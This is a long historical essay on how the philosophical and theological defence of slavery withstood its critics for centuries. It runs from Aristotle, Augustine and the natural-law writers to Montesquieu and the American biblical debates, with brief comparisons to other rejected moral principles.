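# Moral principles that survived centuries of scrutiny before being rejected

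## What does it mean for a moral principle to survive scrutiny?

From Aristotle in the fourth century BC to the middle of the eighteenth century AD, most of the philosophers, theologians and jurists who asked whether one person may own another concluded that it was permissible under some conditions. Almost nobody thinks so now. The permissibility of slavery is the clearest case of a moral principle that learned people examined and defended for centuries before most of the world rejected it, but there are others. People long used natural-law arguments, which claim to derive moral rules from human nature and its proper ends, to condemn sexual acts that could not lead to conception. In a related tradition, women had a lower moral standing than men, and animals had hardly any. These cases raise the question of how much a principle's survival counts as evidence for it. That question applies to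 any principle that people accept today because nobody has refuted it, including those that researchers test by having AI systems search for counterexamples.

Aristotle examined the case against slavery and still defended it. In *Politics*, he reports opponents who held that a master's rule is contrary to nature, that only law separates the slave from the free man, and that slavery is therefore unjust. He asks whether all slavery violates nature and argues that it does not, but he grants that his opponents are partly right, since some people are slaves only because an enemy captured them. Lowe (2019), in *Aristotle's Defense of Slavery*, explains how so insightful a philosopher could get so basic a moral question wrong by saying that even brilliant people can fail to examine their own beliefs and their society's customs critically. This explanation has some merit, but it understates how closely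 Aristotle examined the principle.

Still, "two thousand years of scrutiny" is a generous description, because few direct attacks on slavery survive from antiquity. The fiercest is a three-paragraph passage in a homily by Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, who called slavery sinful in itself. In *The 'Whole Humanity'*, Hart (2001) finds nothing quite comparable in any other ancient text, Christian, Jewish or pagan. Huffmaster (2019) complains that commentators have made bombastic claims about the passage and have seldom asked why Gregory wrote it. Gregory's elder brother, Basil of Caesarea, disagreed. The teaching website Abolition Seminar quotes Basil as holding that a man without intelligence and self-control is better off as another's possession.

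The early modern record is much larger. *Slavery in Early Modern Philosophy 1500-1765* (Jorati 2026) collects thirty-four philosophical texts on slavery. Peter Park, reviewing Jorati's earlier book on the eighteenth century, reports that she worked through more than two hundred primary texts from that century, by around fifty authors. Slavery did receive real scrutiny, but it was spread very unevenly over time, so counting the centuries exaggerates how much there was.

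### Principles, counterexamples and shared assumptions

A moral principle is a general claim about what is right, wrong or permitted that can be applied to particular cases. For example, the principle "The victor in a war may keep his captives as slaves" implies that a victorious soldier may keep a sailor he has captured as a slave. In this report, a principle survives scrutiny as long as people who have seriously examined it continue to accept it.

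A counterexample is a case in which a principle implies a conclusion that the people examining it judge to be wrong. Aristotle gives one against the victor's right. If capture were enough to make someone a slave, he writes, men of the highest rank and their children would be slaves whenever they or their parents were captured and sold. He expects his readers to find this absurd, and adds that Greeks dislike calling other Greeks slaves and keep the word for barbarians.

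The phrase "its examiners judge" is important. A captive from Thrace fits the principle just as well as a Greek nobleman does, and loses as much, but those readers did not see him as a counterexample because the verdict on him did not trouble them. A well-known case can go centuries without refuting a principle if everyone who considers it is content with the result.

A shared assumption is a premise that both the defenders and the critics of a principle hold, and so leave unexamined in their dispute. Natural-law theorists of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries shared one about slavery. As Jorati (2019) describes them in *Leibniz on Slavery and the Ownership of Human Beings*, writers such as Grotius, Pufendorf and Locke typically thought human beings were naturally free, but found it fairly uncontroversial that a person could lose that freedom by submitting to a master in exchange for food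 and shelter, or by being captured in a just war. They argued about whether the child of a slave is born a slave, but both sides assumed that the parent could rightfully have become a slave.

Philosophers today mostly handle principles and counterexamples by a method John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* defines it as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements in the light of relevant argument and theory. Suppose someone holds that lying is always wrong, then imagines a murderer at the door asking where her friend is hiding, and judges that she ought to lie. She can amend the principle to allow lies that prevent a murder, or keep the principle and give up the judgement, and she goes on adjusting until the two agree. In the "wide" version of the method, she must also weigh rival principles, the arguments for them,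 and background theories on subjects such as psychology and society.

Critics of reflective equilibrium object that the judgements it starts from may rest on prejudice. Rawls tried to exclude such judgements by admitting only those that people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain or lose by the answer. The last condition rules out a slave-owner, but a theologian who owned no slaves might have met it and could still have reached an equilibrium that included slavery, provided that his judgements about captives fitted his theories of war and punishment. Defenders reply that people can use wide reflection to consider evidence of bias and correct for it, but they can do this only once somebody in the discussion has that evidence and the others are willing to count it.

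### What survives: a principle, an application or a practice

"Slavery survived its critics" can mean that a principle, an application of it, or a practice survived. The principle is the general claim that one person may rightfully own another. An application is a conclusion people draw from the principle about a class of cases, such as that slavery passes from mother to child, or that Greeks may enslave barbarians but not other Greeks. The practice is what people and institutions do, such as trading slaves, raiding for captives, and making laws on runaways.

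Much of the older criticism of slavery was about how it was applied. HuffPost quotes the classicist Robert Schlaifer's conclusion that many pagan critics protested against slavery "as it was" but never doubted that the institution was just "if properly applied". Hart similarly reads the Roman Stoic Seneca and the preacher John Chrysostom as seeing slavery as a domestic necessity that brutal owners too often abused. Jorati finds that the active disputes among natural lawyers were about slavery by birth and how far a master's rights extend. Hobbes and Locke gave the master absolute rights over a captive from a just war, and others gave him far less.

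Disputes like these can be sincere, last for generations, and even improve some slaves' lives without anyone questioning the principle itself. A hundred years of argument over whether slavery passes by birth should therefore count as a century of testing for that application of the principle, but as almost none for the claim that a human being can be property.

The date slavery was abolished is a poor guide to when people stopped believing it was right. By the end of the Middle Ages, Europeans had largely stopped enslaving fellow Christians in Europe, but their jurists still set out the grounds on which enslavement would be legitimate, so the principle outlived much of the practice. Elsewhere the practice lasted longer. According to The New York Review of Books, Philadelphia Quakers led the founding of the first antislavery society in 1775 and Vermont outlawed slavery in its 1777 constitution,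 but Brazil, the last country in the New World to abolish it, did so only in 1888. Saudi Arabia did not abolish it until 1962, according to Patheos, fourteen years after the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

### Refuted, abandoned, or kept by a few

Refuting a principle means showing that it is false, using premises that its defenders accept or have good reason to accept. People may abandon a principle because of an argument, a lost war, a change in the economy or the death of its last able defenders. Abandonment does not by itself show that the principle was false, since people can also abandon true beliefs. A minority may keep a principle, often in a narrower form, long after most people have dropped it.

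Americans who defended slavery do not seem to have thought that anyone had refuted their position. According to EBSCO (2023), southern apologists such as the professor Thomas R. Dew stopped merely excusing slavery in the early 1830s and began to argue for its virtues. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished it in 1865, after a civil war. Someone might still have refuted the principle much earlier, since an argument can succeed centuries before it persuades people.

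In *Why was Slavery Wrong?*, David Ellerman points out that a minority of writers, from antiquity almost to the present, have defended slavery on the basis of consent or contract. As late as 1974, the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought that a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery. The usual modern explanation of why slavery was wrong, that it was involuntary, does not refute this defense.

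The table sets out the main cases. Women and animals have separate rows because their histories diverge, and the dates are rough.

| Principle | Main defenders | Early critics | Rough date of rejection | Who still holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person may rightfully own another | Aristotle; Basil; Grotius, Pufendorf and Locke (on limited grounds); Dew | Aristotle's unnamed opponents; Gregory of Nyssa; Leibniz (about 1703, unpublished) | From the 1770s; nearly worldwide by the mid-twentieth century | A few libertarians, for voluntary contracts; some religious extremists |
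| Sexual acts closed to procreation are wrong by nature | Augustine; Thomas Aquinas | Jeremy Bentham (about 1785, unpublished) | Twentieth century, and only in part; the Anglican bishops allowed some contraception in 1930 | The Catholic Church in its official teaching; some natural-law philosophers |
| Men should by nature rule women | Aristotle; Aquinas | Plato, in part; Christine de Pizan (1405); Mary Wollstonecraft (1792) | Nineteenth and twentieth centuries | Religious traditionalists who teach male headship, many of whom affirm equal worth |
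| Animals do not count morally for their own sake | Aristotle; Aquinas; Kant | Porphyry (third century); Bentham (1789) | Among philosophers, largely since the 1970s; incomplete | Some contractualist philosophers |

The rejection is close to complete only in the first row. One can call the belief that slavery is permissible an error without much argument. Calling the natural-law view of sex an error means taking a side in an ongoing dispute, and the view's defenders would say that the majority abandoned it without refuting it.

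### Mill's standing invitation

The best-known case for trusting principles that have survived criticism comes from John Stuart Mill's argument against censorship in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill says that anyone who silences an opinion because he is sure it is false treats his own certainty as absolute certainty, and so assumes that he is infallible. He then considers the objection that governments also rely on fallible judgement when they levy taxes and fight wars, so they should be allowed to suppress harmful falsehoods on the same basis.

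Mill argues that fallible people can reasonably act on an opinion if nobody has refuted it despite every opportunity to do so. If they assume it is true in order to prevent others from refuting it, they lose their only ground for relying on it. People make mistakes constantly, but they can correct them through experience and discussion, and they need the discussion because few facts are clear without interpretation. Mill therefore concludes that our best-warranted beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". If nobody accepts the invitation, or critics try and fail, we are still far from certain, but we have done what the present state of human reason allows.

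The argument requires that critics could have found the fault if there was one, and free speech does not guarantee that. Mill's own example is Newton's physics, and he says even that would deserve less trust if nobody were free to question it. In the year he published this, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. Physicists were free to conclude that the theory was wrong, but they lacked an alternative that could account for the shift until Einstein produced one in 1915.

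The condition is harder to meet for a moral principle. Mercury's orbit shifted whether or not anyone expected it to, but people can recognise a moral counterexample only through their own judgement of the case. If their judgement has the same fault as the principle, more critics and time will do little to expose it. Aristotle's opponents on slavery were evidently free enough to state their view, and he answered them in writing, so a lack of the open discussion that Mill prescribed does not by itself explain why slavery lasted in his time.

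Mill partly recognized this. He remarks that the same causes that made a man a Churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking, and that every age has held opinions that later ages thought absurd. He also says that a better truth will be found "when the human mind is capable of receiving it", which comes close to conceding the condition. His remedy is to hear people of every opinion, but that helps only if the right objection is in circulation, and sometimes it was not. Jorati notes, for example, that Leibniz never published his argument of about 1703 against the ownership of human beings.

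A moral principle may survive scrutiny because it is sound, because its critics share the assumption that hides its fault, because someone has silenced them, because powerful people profit from it, or because its defenders add an exception for each counterexample. When someone asked on the website AskPhilosophers why, if slavery is so obviously wrong, people took so long to recognise it, Garfield (2005) blamed self-interest and remarked that people are slow to abandon an ideology with material interests behind it.

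## How did the defence of slavery withstand its critics before 1750?

Self-interest explains why slave-owners wanted a defence of slavery, but not how that defence withstood criticism. Before 1750 there were two defences. Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature. Roman lawyers, and the theologians and natural-law writers who borrowed from them, held that everyone is free by nature but can lose that freedom, most often by capture in war. Critics damaged Aristotle's argument much more than the lawyers' argument, partly because the lawyers had already conceded most of the critics' points.

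### Natural slavery

Aristotle makes his case in the first book of *Politics*, in roughly five steps:

1. A household needs tools in order to live, and some of its tools are alive. A slave is a living possession of this kind.
2. A slave by nature is a human being who by nature belongs to someone else. (This is only a definition, and there may be nobody who fits it.)
3. Wherever parts make up a whole, one part rules and another obeys, to the benefit of both. The soul rules the body as a master rules a slave, and tame animals are better off under human rule.
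4. If some people fall as far below others as the body falls below the soul, and physical work is the best they can do, they too are better off under a master.
5. There are such people. They can follow reasoning when someone else does it, but they have none of their own.

He concludes that for some people slavery is both beneficial and just.

Nearly the whole argument depends on the fifth step, for which Aristotle offers very little evidence. He says that nature would like to give slaves strong bodies and free men upright ones, but that the opposite often happens, and that the beauty of a soul is harder to see than the beauty of a body. So nobody can identify a natural slave by looking. This makes the argument very hard to refute by counterexample. Suppose a critic points to a slave who runs his master's business and could plainly run his own. Aristotle can agree that the man ought to be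 free, and add that he never was a natural slave. The example then shows that someone enslaved the wrong man, but it doesn't refute the claim that natural slaves exist.

The critics Aristotle reports included jurists who detested the idea that one man should be another's slave merely because the other was stronger. Schofield, in *Ideology and Philosophy in Aristotle's Theory of Slavery*, quotes similar views from surviving fragments. The orator Alcidamas said that nature had made no one a slave, and the comic poet Philemon said that a slave has the same flesh as anyone else. Aristotle concedes a lot to such critics. He admits that capture can enslave the wrong people, and that birth is an unreliable guide to who is naturally free, because good parents do not always have good children. He also says that master and slave have no common interest and are not friends where only law and force hold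 the slave. But he argues that people who refuse to call a captured nobleman a slave must already share his view that some people deserve slavery and others do not.

Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle's theory of natural slavery was honest philosophy or a rationalisation of the society he lived in. Schofield looked for ideology in it, meaning a belief that serves a group's interests and that people hold because of their social position or interests, whatever reasons they give. To his surprise, he mostly failed to find it. Aristotle usually begins from reputable opinions, but here he rejects most of them and argues from first principles. He also asks what a slave is before he asks whether there are any. Schofield points out that a slave-owner who took the theory seriously would have to wonder whether his own slave was too shrewd to be a natural one. But Schofield admits that Aristotle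 assumed, more or less without thinking, that most actual slaves were natural slaves. Aristotle's will also provided for freeing some of his slaves, who were presumably not natural slaves, though he had kept them as slaves until then.

El Nabolsy (2019), in *Aristotle on Natural Slavery*, replies that Aristotle could not have treated the question as open. Citizens of his ideal city need leisure to develop virtue, so other people must farm the land, and Aristotle says that these should be slaves or non-Greek subjects. If the ideal city is just and needs slaves, he had to assume from the start that some slavery is just. This is a good argument that Aristotle badly wanted to find slavery just, although he could still have believed it was for the reasons he gave. The two scholars agree that the weakest point is his claim that non-Greeks cannot deliberate. He never argued for it properly, and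 elsewhere in *Politics* he describes Asians as intelligent and skilled. Yet his readers learned whom they could enslave much more from this claim than from the theory.

The theory also has an internal difficulty. In his *Ethics*, Aristotle says that a master rules for his own benefit, as a tyrant does, and has nothing in common with his slave. In his *Politics*, he says that slavery benefits them both. Lockwood (2007), in *Is Natural Slavery Beneficial?*, thinks the two claims can be reconciled, because Aristotle distinguishes a benefit that two people share from one that a whole shares with its part, and regards the slave as part of the master. But Lockwood doubts that this distinction makes much sense between two human beings.

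Lockwood also quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams, who called Aristotle's defence "a disaster". In *Shame and Necessity* (1993), Williams argued that it was also unusual. Most Greeks, he thought, saw slavery as necessary but did not infer that it was just. They saw enslavement as a catastrophe that could happen to anyone, but they could not imagine a decent life without slaves, so they did not pursue the question of justice. Aristotle himself remarks that masters would need no slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. The lack of discussion in the sources also fits this view. Schofield notes, for example, that Plato hardly mentions slaves in his ideal state. But people who thought slavery was fine might have said just as little about it. If Williams is right, most Greeks accepted slavery because they believed there was no workable alternative, not because they held a moral principle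 that a critic could have refuted. Showing that slavery was unjust would have done little to change that belief. El Nabolsy observes that even the ancient thinkers who recognised slavery as unjust never called for its abolition.

### From Seneca to Augustine

The Stoics rejected the idea of natural slavery. They thought that all human beings share in reason, and that the slavery that matters is slavery to one's own passions. In *On Master and Slave*, a letter from the 60s AD, Seneca reminds his friend Lucilius that a slave comes from the same stock as his master and breathes, lives and dies on equal terms with him. He describes slaves who stand hungry through their master's dinner and are beaten if they cough. He says that bad luck could make anyone a slave, and lists queens, kings and philosophers to whom it happened.

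Seneca does not go on to ask by what right anyone owns a slave, though these beliefs could have led him to. He says he would rather not get into so large a question, and advises treating inferiors as you would like your betters to treat you. He tells Lucilius to eat with the slaves who deserve it and to punish with words instead of the whip. When Seneca imagines a critic accusing him of offering slaves their freedom, he replies that he only wants them to respect their masters instead of fearing them.

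Gregory of Nyssa attacked slave ownership itself. His fourth homily on Ecclesiastes, from around 380, discusses a verse in which King Solomon boasts of the slaves he has bought. Pearse (2019) reprints the passage in *A fuller extract from Gregory of Nyssa on the evils of slavery*. Breedlove and Fogleman (2024), in *Mirrors of Death, Images of God*, reduce its argument to three premises: human beings share one nature, that nature is free, and God made them the rulers of everything that lacks reason. Gregory draws an absurd consequence from the third. Whoever sells a man also sells the man's property. God gave mankind the earth, so the sale would include the land, the islands and the sea, and no buyer could pay for it. Gregory adds that not even God would enslave anyone, since God does not take back his gifts.

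Then he asks what would be left of the owner's claim if worms ate the deed of sale. Master and slave suffer the same illnesses, have the same organs and turn to the same dust, so the only difference between them is the legal title. This objection applies to every way of acquiring a slave, including the most scrupulous.

Scholars still argue about what Gregory wanted his hearers to do. Huffmaster points out that he neither calls for abolition nor clearly orders anyone to free their slaves. Ilaria Ramelli considers him an abolitionist, while Susanna Elm thinks he was using a rhetorical device at best. Others say his real target was the owner's pride, since the rest of the homily is about luxury and greed. Breedlove and Fogleman think this reading underrates how much he says about the slave's freedom, and the text seems to support them. His premises rule out slavery altogether, whatever he intended.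 But they took up only a page or two of a sermon, and no defender of slavery seems to have answered them.

Some forty years later, in *City of God*, Augustine starts from the same verse of Genesis but still concludes that slavery is just. He agrees that God gave man dominion over the beasts and not over other men, and that nobody is a slave by nature. But he adds the premise that nobody falls into slavery except by God's judgement. Even when wicked men win a war, he argues, God is humbling the losers. He therefore considers slavery a punishment for sin, and says slaves should serve their masters with good will until God puts an end to all human rule.

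Augustine holds that slavery is a punishment for sin, and he raises the obvious counterexample himself, a good man whose master is a bad one. He replies that the master is worse off, as a slave to his own lusts, and that even Daniel, a righteous man, blamed his captivity on his own sins and those of his people. If everyone is a sinner, no slave is innocent enough to be a counterexample.

Roman law had made a similar concession. The jurist Florentinus, quoted in the emperor Justinian's *Digest*, defined slavery as subjection to another person's ownership, contrary to nature. Aristotle's opponents had objected that slavery was contrary to nature. By the sixth century, Roman law accepted this point in its definition of slavery but still allowed the practice.

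### Valladolid

Aristotle's theory of natural slavery disappeared from view in the early Church and returned in the thirteenth century, when Thomas Aquinas and others took up his work again. It mattered most after Spain conquered much of the Americas. In April 1550, according to EBSCO's *In Defense of the Indians*, Charles V ordered a halt to further conquests until jurists and theologians had considered whether such conquests were ethical. That August a panel met at Valladolid to hear Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, who had translated Aristotle's *Politics*, and Bartolomé de Las Casas, a Dominican friar with decades of experience in the colonies.

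Sepúlveda's main argument was that barbarians are slaves by nature and the Indians are barbarians, so the Indians are slaves by nature and it is just to make war on them if they refuse to obey. Aristotle's authority put the first premise almost beyond dispute, so the debate was mainly about whether the Indians were barbarians.

Columbia College's *The New World* reprints parts of the dialogue in which Sepúlveda set out his case. One speaker raises the lawyers' point that all men were born free. The other, who speaks for Sepúlveda, answers that lawyers use "slavery" to mean an accident of force and law, while philosophers use it to mean inferior intelligence together with barbarous customs. He says the planned cities, commerce and elected kings that the Spanish had found in Mexico show only that the Indians are not bears or monkeys. He argues that their craftsmanship proves nothing, since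 spiders also make things that no human can imitate, and that their willing obedience to their kings shows they have servile souls. It is hard to think of anything the Mexicans could have done that he would have accepted as evidence against his view.

Las Casas, in *In Defense of the Indians*, grants that some barbarians are too dull-witted to govern themselves and are by nature unfit to rule. But Aristotle also describes barbarians who have lawful governments, and Las Casas says that the Indians, with their kings, judges, laws and trade, are barbarians of that sort at most. As a counterexample, he notes that Roman writers had called the Spanish wild and barbaric, and asks whether that entitled the Romans to divide the Spaniards up among themselves and send them down the mines. As with Aristotle's case of the captured nobleman, the people judging this example could picture themselves as the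 victims.

Las Casas also makes a broader argument that even if the Indians were as stupid as Sepúlveda claims, they would have no duty to submit. Natural law obliges people to do many things, such as becoming virtuous, that nobody may force them to do. So not even a truly wise man may make an ignorant barbarian give up his liberty. If that is right, nobody may enslave people on the grounds that they are natural slaves.

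The panel announced no winner. Spanish law had already forbidden the enslavement of Indians in 1542, so the outcome mattered more for conquest than for slavery. The argument also did nothing for Africans, since defenders of their enslavement did not usually appeal to Aristotle.

The University of Minnesota's *Parenthesis* quotes Las Casas's proposal of 1516 that the colonists be allowed "Negro and white slaves" from Castile in compensation for giving up their Indians. In a passage translated as *How the slave trade from Africa to the Americas began*, he recalls that settlers had promised to free their Indians if he got them a licence for a dozen Black slaves, and that the royal council then licensed 4,000. He later repented, and wrote that the captivity of the Africans was as unjust as that of the Indians. But he was objecting to how the Portuguese took slaves, which he said he had not seen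 was so unjust, in words quoted in Christian History Institute's *Transatlantic tragedy*. The history in which he wrote this was not printed until 1875.

### Titles to slaves

A title to slaves is a supposed justification for holding someone as a slave, such as capture in a just war, consent, punishment for a crime, or birth to a slave mother. Seventeenth-century natural-law writers held that people are free by nature, so they had to justify slavery by such titles, and they disagreed about which were valid. The table compares Hugo Grotius's *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625), Samuel Pufendorf's *On the Law of Nature and Nations* (1672) and John Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* (1689).

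| Title | Grotius | Pufendorf | Locke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture in war | The law of nations makes captives in a formal war slaves, whichever side was in the right; conscience allows much less | Valid once the captive promises service in return for his life | Valid only against people who fought in an unjust war and so forfeited their lives |
| Consent | Valid: lifelong work for lifelong keep | Valid, and probably how slavery began | Invalid: nobody has absolute power over his own life, so nobody can hand it over |
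| Birth | Valid, since the mother's master feeds the child | Valid, for much the same reason | Invalid by implication: a conqueror gains no power over his captives' children |

The theories that justified slavery also set real limits on it. Grotius thought that a master who killed a slave at will did wrong even where the law did not punish him, and Pufendorf insisted that a slave is still a human being whom the owner must not treat like his other goods. Locke's version was so strict that it would have freed practically every slave in the English colonies, since few of them had taken part in an unjust war and none of their children had. But they remained slaves, and Locke himself invested in the Royal African Company, which traded in slaves, and helped to write the Fundamental Constitutions of Carolina, which gave every freeman absolute power over his slaves. People could accept a theory of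 rightful title that condemned nearly all existing slavery and still carry on much as before.

### Working through capture in a just war

Most of these writers treated capture in war as the main ground for rightfully owning slaves, and this ground shows most clearly how the defence withstood criticism. In outline, the argument went as follows. A ruler with proper authority may go to war for a just cause, such as repelling an attack or punishing a serious wrong. His soldiers may kill the enemies who fight them. Someone who may kill an enemy may do him a lesser harm instead, so he may spare the man and keep him as a slave. Because the captor owns the slave, he may sell him, and the buyer gets the same right.

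The idea that slavery was a mercy to captives was very old. Augustine repeats a popular derivation of the Latin word for slave, *servus*, from *servare*, to preserve, because victors spared captives they might have killed. Grotius thought that the law of nations gave captors such great power over their captives so that they would have a reason to spare them.

Suppose that soldiers seize a man on the coast of Guinea, a Portuguese trader buys him, and a planter in Havana buys him from the trader. A critic might object that the war was only a raid for captives, that the man was a farmer who never fought, or that the trader lied about where he came from. A defender of slavery can agree with any of these objections, and may well be shocked. If the war was a raid, for example, he can accept that the man was kidnapped and ought to go free. The objections show that one of the conditions was missing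 in this case, but not that the enslavement would have been wrong if the conditions had been met. Saying "he is no lawful slave, because the war was unjust" rather suggests that a just war would have made him one.

Defenders of slavery held that if a war was just and a captive was liable to death, his captor was entitled to enslave him. A critic could have proved that every war in West Africa for a century had been a slave raid without refuting this conditional principle. To refute it, he needed a case in which the war was just and the captive was guilty, but enslaving him was still wrong. Almost nobody looked for such a case, because the captives who troubled people's consciences were innocent.

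Spanish and Portuguese theologians examined slavery with great care. Tomás de Mercado, a Dominican who wrote for the merchants of Seville, argued in 1569 that the African trade was so full of fraud and violence that nobody could take part in it with a clear conscience. He still accepted that people could be legitimately enslaved through war, as punishment for crime, or through sale by needy parents. The Jesuit Luis de Molina questioned traders in Lisbon and condemned much of what they told him, but he thought that someone who had bought a slave in good faith could keep him unless the enslavement proved to be unjust. Planters in Brazil could not investigate wars in Angola and did not want to, so this rule protected nearly every slave owner.

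### Bodin, Jaca and Moirans

The French jurist Jean Bodin challenged a claim that the other critics left alone, that enslaving a prisoner is an act of charity because the victor could have killed him. In his *Six Books of the Commonwealth* (1576), he calls this the charity of robbers and pirates, who boast of having given life to the people they did not murder. His objection applies to enslaving any captive, even one taken in a just war, because the power to do someone a greater harm does not create a right to do him a lesser one.

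Bodin also takes up the argument that slavery could not have lasted so long, among so many peoples, if it were against nature. He answers that this reasoning holds for things like fire and stones, which cannot depart from the laws God gave them, but not for human beings, who choose and often choose badly. He points out that nearly every people had once practised human sacrifice and thought it pious. He adds that slaves revolt and masters become cruel, and he recommends teaching slaves a trade before freeing them.

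Nobody persecuted Bodin for opposing slavery. His book went through many editions and came out in English in 1606, but readers valued it for its theory of sovereignty and mostly ignored the chapter on slavery. Grotius knew the book well, yet half a century later he still explained the enslavement of captives as a way of saving their lives.

Two Capuchin friars had a much harder time. Francisco José de Jaca, from Aragon, and Epifanio de Moirans, from Franche-Comté, met in Havana in 1681. They preached that the Africans there were free, and that their owners had to release them and pay them for their past work. They refused absolution to owners who would not agree. Each also wrote a treatise arguing that none of the accepted titles covered these people. They said everyone knew how the traders got their captives, so no buyer could claim to be acting in good faith. Their argument mostly stayed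 within the theory of titles and was less radical in principle than Bodin's or Gregory's, but it was far more radical in practice because they told particular owners to free particular people at once.

Some people before 1750 could therefore see what was wrong with slavery. Gregory and Bodin rejected the ownership of people on grounds their opponents could understand, and the two friars saw that the accepted theory, if applied honestly, condemned the slavery around them. Bodin's readers ignored him on this point. Church officials in Havana arrested and excommunicated the friars, and the crown shipped them to Spain and did not let them return to America. In 1686 the Holy Office in Rome endorsed a set of propositions very close to theirs, but neither Spain nor Portugal enforced them. The friars' two treatises lay in archives until the 1980s.

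In 1685 the affair led Charles II of Spain to ask the Council of the Indies whether the trade in Africans was lawful. The Council replied that the colonies could not survive without it, and that the king could in good conscience rely on the many learned authors who approved of the trade and on the long custom behind it. Bodin had answered the argument from long custom more than a hundred years earlier.

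## What ended the defence of slavery?

In 1748 the French magistrate Montesquieu published *The Spirit of the Laws*, which contained the first refutation of the legal grounds for owning slaves that large numbers of educated Europeans read. He argued that neither capture, sale nor birth could make anyone a slave, even if the slave-owner met every condition the lawyers had set.

A soldier, he says, may kill an enemy only when he has to. A captor who keeps his prisoner alive has shown that he did not have to kill him, so he cannot present slavery as a merciful substitute for death. He may hold the prisoner only to prevent him from doing more harm. Nor can a man sell himself into slavery, because a sale requires a price, and everything a slave has, including the payment, belongs to his master. If he cannot sell himself, he certainly cannot sell his unborn child.

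Rousseau repeats some of this in *The Social Contract* (1762) and adds to it. In his view, war is a relation between states, and men are enemies in it only as soldiers, so once they lay down their arms nobody has a right over their lives. Even if the victor did have such a right, a captive who submitted to save his life would owe him nothing, because giving way to force creates no duty. As for consent, Rousseau thinks that an agreement giving one party every right and the other every obligation is not an agreement.

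Montesquieu's and Rousseau's arguments supply the counterexample that earlier critics had not looked for. Suppose a soldier joins an unjust invasion, kills several defenders and then surrenders. Locke would have let his captor enslave him. Montesquieu and Rousseau say that this would still be wrong. A defender of slavery cannot reply that a condition for just enslavement was unmet, because the captor's cause was just and the prisoner was guilty.

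A follower of Locke could reply that the invader deserves death for what he did, even if he is no longer dangerous, and that slavery is a lighter sentence. Against this, Montesquieu argued that the law that hangs a murderer once protected him, whereas the law of slavery never benefits the slave. His argument did not persuade everyone, as the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on slavery makes an exception for people convicted of a crime.

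Montesquieu also weakened his own case. He thought that in very hot countries only the fear of punishment would make people do heavy work, and that slavery there offended reason less. He then wondered, though, whether free men could do such work anywhere with the right encouragement. But his attack on the titles spread widely. William Blackstone repeated it in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765), from which lawyers on both sides of the Atlantic learned the law.

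Yet slave ships carried more captives across the Atlantic in the fifty years after 1750 than in the fifty years before. Some defenders of slavery still said that Africans were lawful captives. Others argued from race, profit or the Bible, and Montesquieu's refutation of the legal grounds for slavery did not address those arguments.

### Inferiority as an effect of slavery

The racial argument for slavery revived Aristotle's idea that some people are slaves by nature. *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments* (Jorati 2025) reconstructs the argument as having two premises: that people may enslave anyone who naturally lacks a certain quality, such as the ability to plan ahead, and that Black people naturally lack it. One of the most popular eighteenth-century replies disputed that any such lack was natural. Critics said that if enslaved people were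 ignorant, idle or dishonest, slavery had made them so.

John Woolman, a Quaker tailor in New Jersey, asked white readers in 1754 whether they would be any less abject than enslaved Black people if they and their ancestors had lived in constant servitude, without books or good company. The English theologian John Wesley pointed to Africans in Africa, who he said had the same motives and opportunities as Europeans and were in no way inferior to them. In 1794, Absalom Jones and Richard Allen, two Black clergymen in Philadelphia, proposed an experiment in which white people would raise some Black children with the same care and prospects as their own, to see how they turned out.

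This was a good answer to the second premise, but Jorati points out that it didn't challenge the first. Someone could accept the whole argument and still believe that it was permissible to enslave a race that really was inferior by nature. (Many of these authors rejected that premise elsewhere.) They also tended to agree that enslaved people were lazy, thieving and stupid, rather than question this. Few asked whether stealing from a slave-owner was a vice. One who did was Thomas Jefferson, who owned slaves and suspected that Black people were less intelligent by nature. He wrote that a man whom the laws of property do not protect has little reason to respect them.

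The concession had practical consequences. Benjamin Rush, a physician in Philadelphia, argued that nature could not have intended Black people for slavery, since it corrupted them. He then proposed to free the young gradually but to keep in slavery, "for the good of society", those he thought it had made unfit for freedom. The French philosopher Condorcet, who also wanted abolition, warned in 1781 that sudden freedom would reduce slaves to misery. Even Jones and seventy-three other free Black Philadelphians said in a 1799 petition that they were not asking for everyone's immediate emancipation, though this may have been tactical.

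Both the defenders and many of the critics therefore assumed that enslaved people were, for the moment, inferior. These critics still rejected slavery, but the assumption made it easier for them to accept a few more decades of it.

### Thornwell, Wayland and the plain reading of scripture

American defenders of slavery also made an argument that did not draw on Aristotle or the Roman lawyers. EBSCO describes one strand of the Southern case as a blend of biblical literalism and conservative social theory, which the politician John C. Calhoun used to argue that slavery was "a positive good". Its ablest theologian was probably James Henley Thornwell, a Presbyterian minister in South Carolina.

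Thornwell held that the church may condemn only what the Bible condemns, and that the Bible does not condemn slavery. Leviticus permits the Israelites to buy slaves from neighbouring peoples and leave them to their children. Paul tells slaves to obey their masters, and the apostles admitted slave-owners to their churches. In his sermon *The Rights and the Duties of Masters* (1850), Thornwell insisted that Black people share one blood with whites. He answered the objection that nobody can own a human being by saying that the master owns only the slave's labour, although the law of his state, South Carolina, classed slaves as personal property.

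He also had an answer to the Golden Rule, which he read as requiring a master to treat his slaves as he would feel entitled to be treated if he were a slave. Seneca had given Lucilius much the same advice.

Francis Wayland, a Baptist minister and president of Brown University, argued against slavery in a published exchange of letters with Richard Fuller, a Southern minister, in 1845. He argued that God had tolerated some things among the ancient Israelites without approving of them. The law of Moses allowed polygamy and easy divorce, and no Baptist on either side thought this made them right for Christians. Wayland said the New Testament did not forbid slavery by name, but it taught principles, such as love of one's neighbour, that would end slavery wherever people applied them. Fuller replied that if slaveholding were a sin, the apostles would hardly have received slaveholders into the church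 without telling them to stop.

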